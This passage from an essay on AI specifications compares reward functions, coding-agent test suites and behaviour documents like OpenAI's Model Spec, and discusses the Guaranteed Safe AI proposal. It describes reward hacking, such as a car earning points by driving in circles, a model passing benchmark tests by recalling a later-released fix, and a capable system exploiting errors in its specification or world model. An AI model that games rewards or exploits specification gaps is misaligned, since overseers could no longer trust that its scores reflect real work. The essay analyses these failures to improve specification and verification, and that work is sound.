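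In its revised Model Spec, OpenAI warns against two mistakes (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The first is following instructions only literally, which will fail in cases nobody anticipated. The second is privately deciding what somebody "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have missed, such as possible regret over an angry email, and leave the decision to the user. The same approach applies to OpenAI's own instructions, including those in the Model Spec. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly treated a written reward as evidence of intent.

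Relying on values probably reduces outright contradictions, because an answer can serve two values to some degree but cannot obey two incompatible rules. It also permits more answers, so a judge has less to check them against. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier version, and their counts don't show which effect is larger.

Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one in practice. He observes that the five values often conflict. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers. Such examples don't teach a model, or a reader, how to resolve difficult cases.

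### Familiar errors and ways to find them

Most of the errors found in formal specifications have counterparts here.

| Error | Reward function | Tests for coding agents | Behaviour document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Ignores passengers' comfort | Accept a patch that breaks untested code | Accepts a refusal that offers no help |
| Too strong | Penalises a lane change that avoids a pedestrian | Require the text "0-0-0" | Contains principles that no answer can satisfy together |
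| Vacuous | Has a crash penalty too small to change the ranking | Pass on the code before the fix | Gives an example with the same answer on any reading |
| Wrong assumption | Expects the learning algorithm to stay the same | Expect that the model has never seen the fix | Expects that the user means well |

The benchmark designers already guard against vacuous test suites by requiring at least one test to fail on the original code, much as Certora's "assert false" check requires that a rule be able to fail. A designer could check a crash penalty similarly, by removing it and seeing whether any two drives swap ranks.

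For some tasks, the model has already seen the fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the project had introduced it in a later release. When a specification requires a detail that the task description leaves out, a model can still pass if it remembers the answer.

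Worked examples are the checking method that transfers best to specifying AI behaviour. Comparing a crash with a parked car takes only two drives and some arithmetic, and it exposed a fault in seven of nine reward functions. Small proofs about particular cases revealed the errors in QBFT in a similar way. The writers of a behaviour document can do the equivalent by taking a difficult request with several candidate answers and choosing among them before consulting their own text.

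Mutation works for tests, as SWE-ABS shows, because a computer can run a wrong patch against them. It is harder to apply to a document. A tester could delete one principle and check whether the judges' verdicts change, but the judges disagree on about a quarter of the answers, so the tester would need many scenarios to tell an effect from noise.

A second reader's restatement helps if that reader is really independent. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, the GPT judge alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks, and requiring Claude to agree reduced this to 4%. Claude alone also flagged 4%, so on those tasks the improvement came from using a better judge rather than from using two.

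### Where the comparison fails

Engineers checking a sorting function agree on what a sorted list is. But for driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake, and the right balance among their interests may vary by region. I(x), the set of outcomes people want, then depends on whose wishes count. OpenAI has sensibly asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Model Spec, but the replies will not necessarily converge on one answer. Some apparent specification errors in a behaviour document are therefore disagreements among people about what the system should do.

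A second difference is that no proof connects the document to the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. When a model breaks a rule, as with the vaccine essay, the rule may be faulty or the training may have failed. A company whose document forbids a good answer also gets no warning from a failed proof. Reviewers may miss the problem too. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed overly strict tests.

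Training also makes a weak specification more dangerous. IronFleet's specification permitted duplicate requests, but its programmers had no reason to exploit this and wrote code that removed them. A learning algorithm raises its score in any way it finds. If a car earns points for moving towards its goal but loses none for moving away, it can earn more by driving in circles than by arriving. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that Knox and colleagues dislike because it blames the program for correctly maximising a faulty function. The closest parallel among the earlier cases is Balancer, where attackers searched for the gap because they could profit from it.

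How often specifications contain gaps is therefore a poor guide to how often those gaps cause harm in trained systems. A gap that had no consequences for years in a verified library might have them within one training run.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes applying formal verification to AI systems. This would require a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in that model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to be responsible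 for showing that a system is safe.

One objection is that such a proof would rest on the specification and the world model, the two parts most likely to be wrong. Experts made such mistakes in IronFleet and QBFT, which were small systems with fairly clear purposes. A safety specification for a general AI system would have to define harm to people, and the world model would cover far more than a computer network. A capable system searching for plans that satisfy the specification might also exploit errors in the specification or the world model, as a learning algorithm exploits errors in its reward.

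A supporter of the proposal can reply that safety requires less than a full account of what people want. In the notation used for postconditions, it is enough that every permitted outcome is acceptable, or

A(x) ⊆ I(x).

A specification that forbids many harmless actions along with the harmful ones still gives a valid guarantee, so its writers can err on the side of caution. They can also begin with a narrow task, for which the world model is manageable. A written specification is also open to inspection and correction, as Arm's was, while nobody can review intended behavior that was never written down.

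This reply works well against the demand for a perfect specification but less well against omissions, because writers cannot be cautious about a harm they have not thought of. Caution also limits what a system can do. A parked car satisfies every rule against collisions, and a developer whose useful system keeps failing its proof will be tempted to relax the specification. Strict rules also do not fix an error in the world model, since a plan may be safe in the model and harmful in reality.

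The closest measured results in 2026 are for ordinary code, not for AI systems acting in the world. SWE-Proof shows that language models can now produce specifications and machine-checked proofs for real software repairs at scale when they start from a known correct fix. The repairs are small, with a median of four added lines. When Ma and colleagues moved to the larger repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, their method succeeded with all three verification tools on 242 of 266 tasks. It failed with every tool on 22 others because the change did not affect anything that preconditions and postconditions can describe. Ma and colleagues use tests and hostile review to check that a specification matches the intention. When their agent had no known fix to start from, its specifications passed review only 56% of the time.
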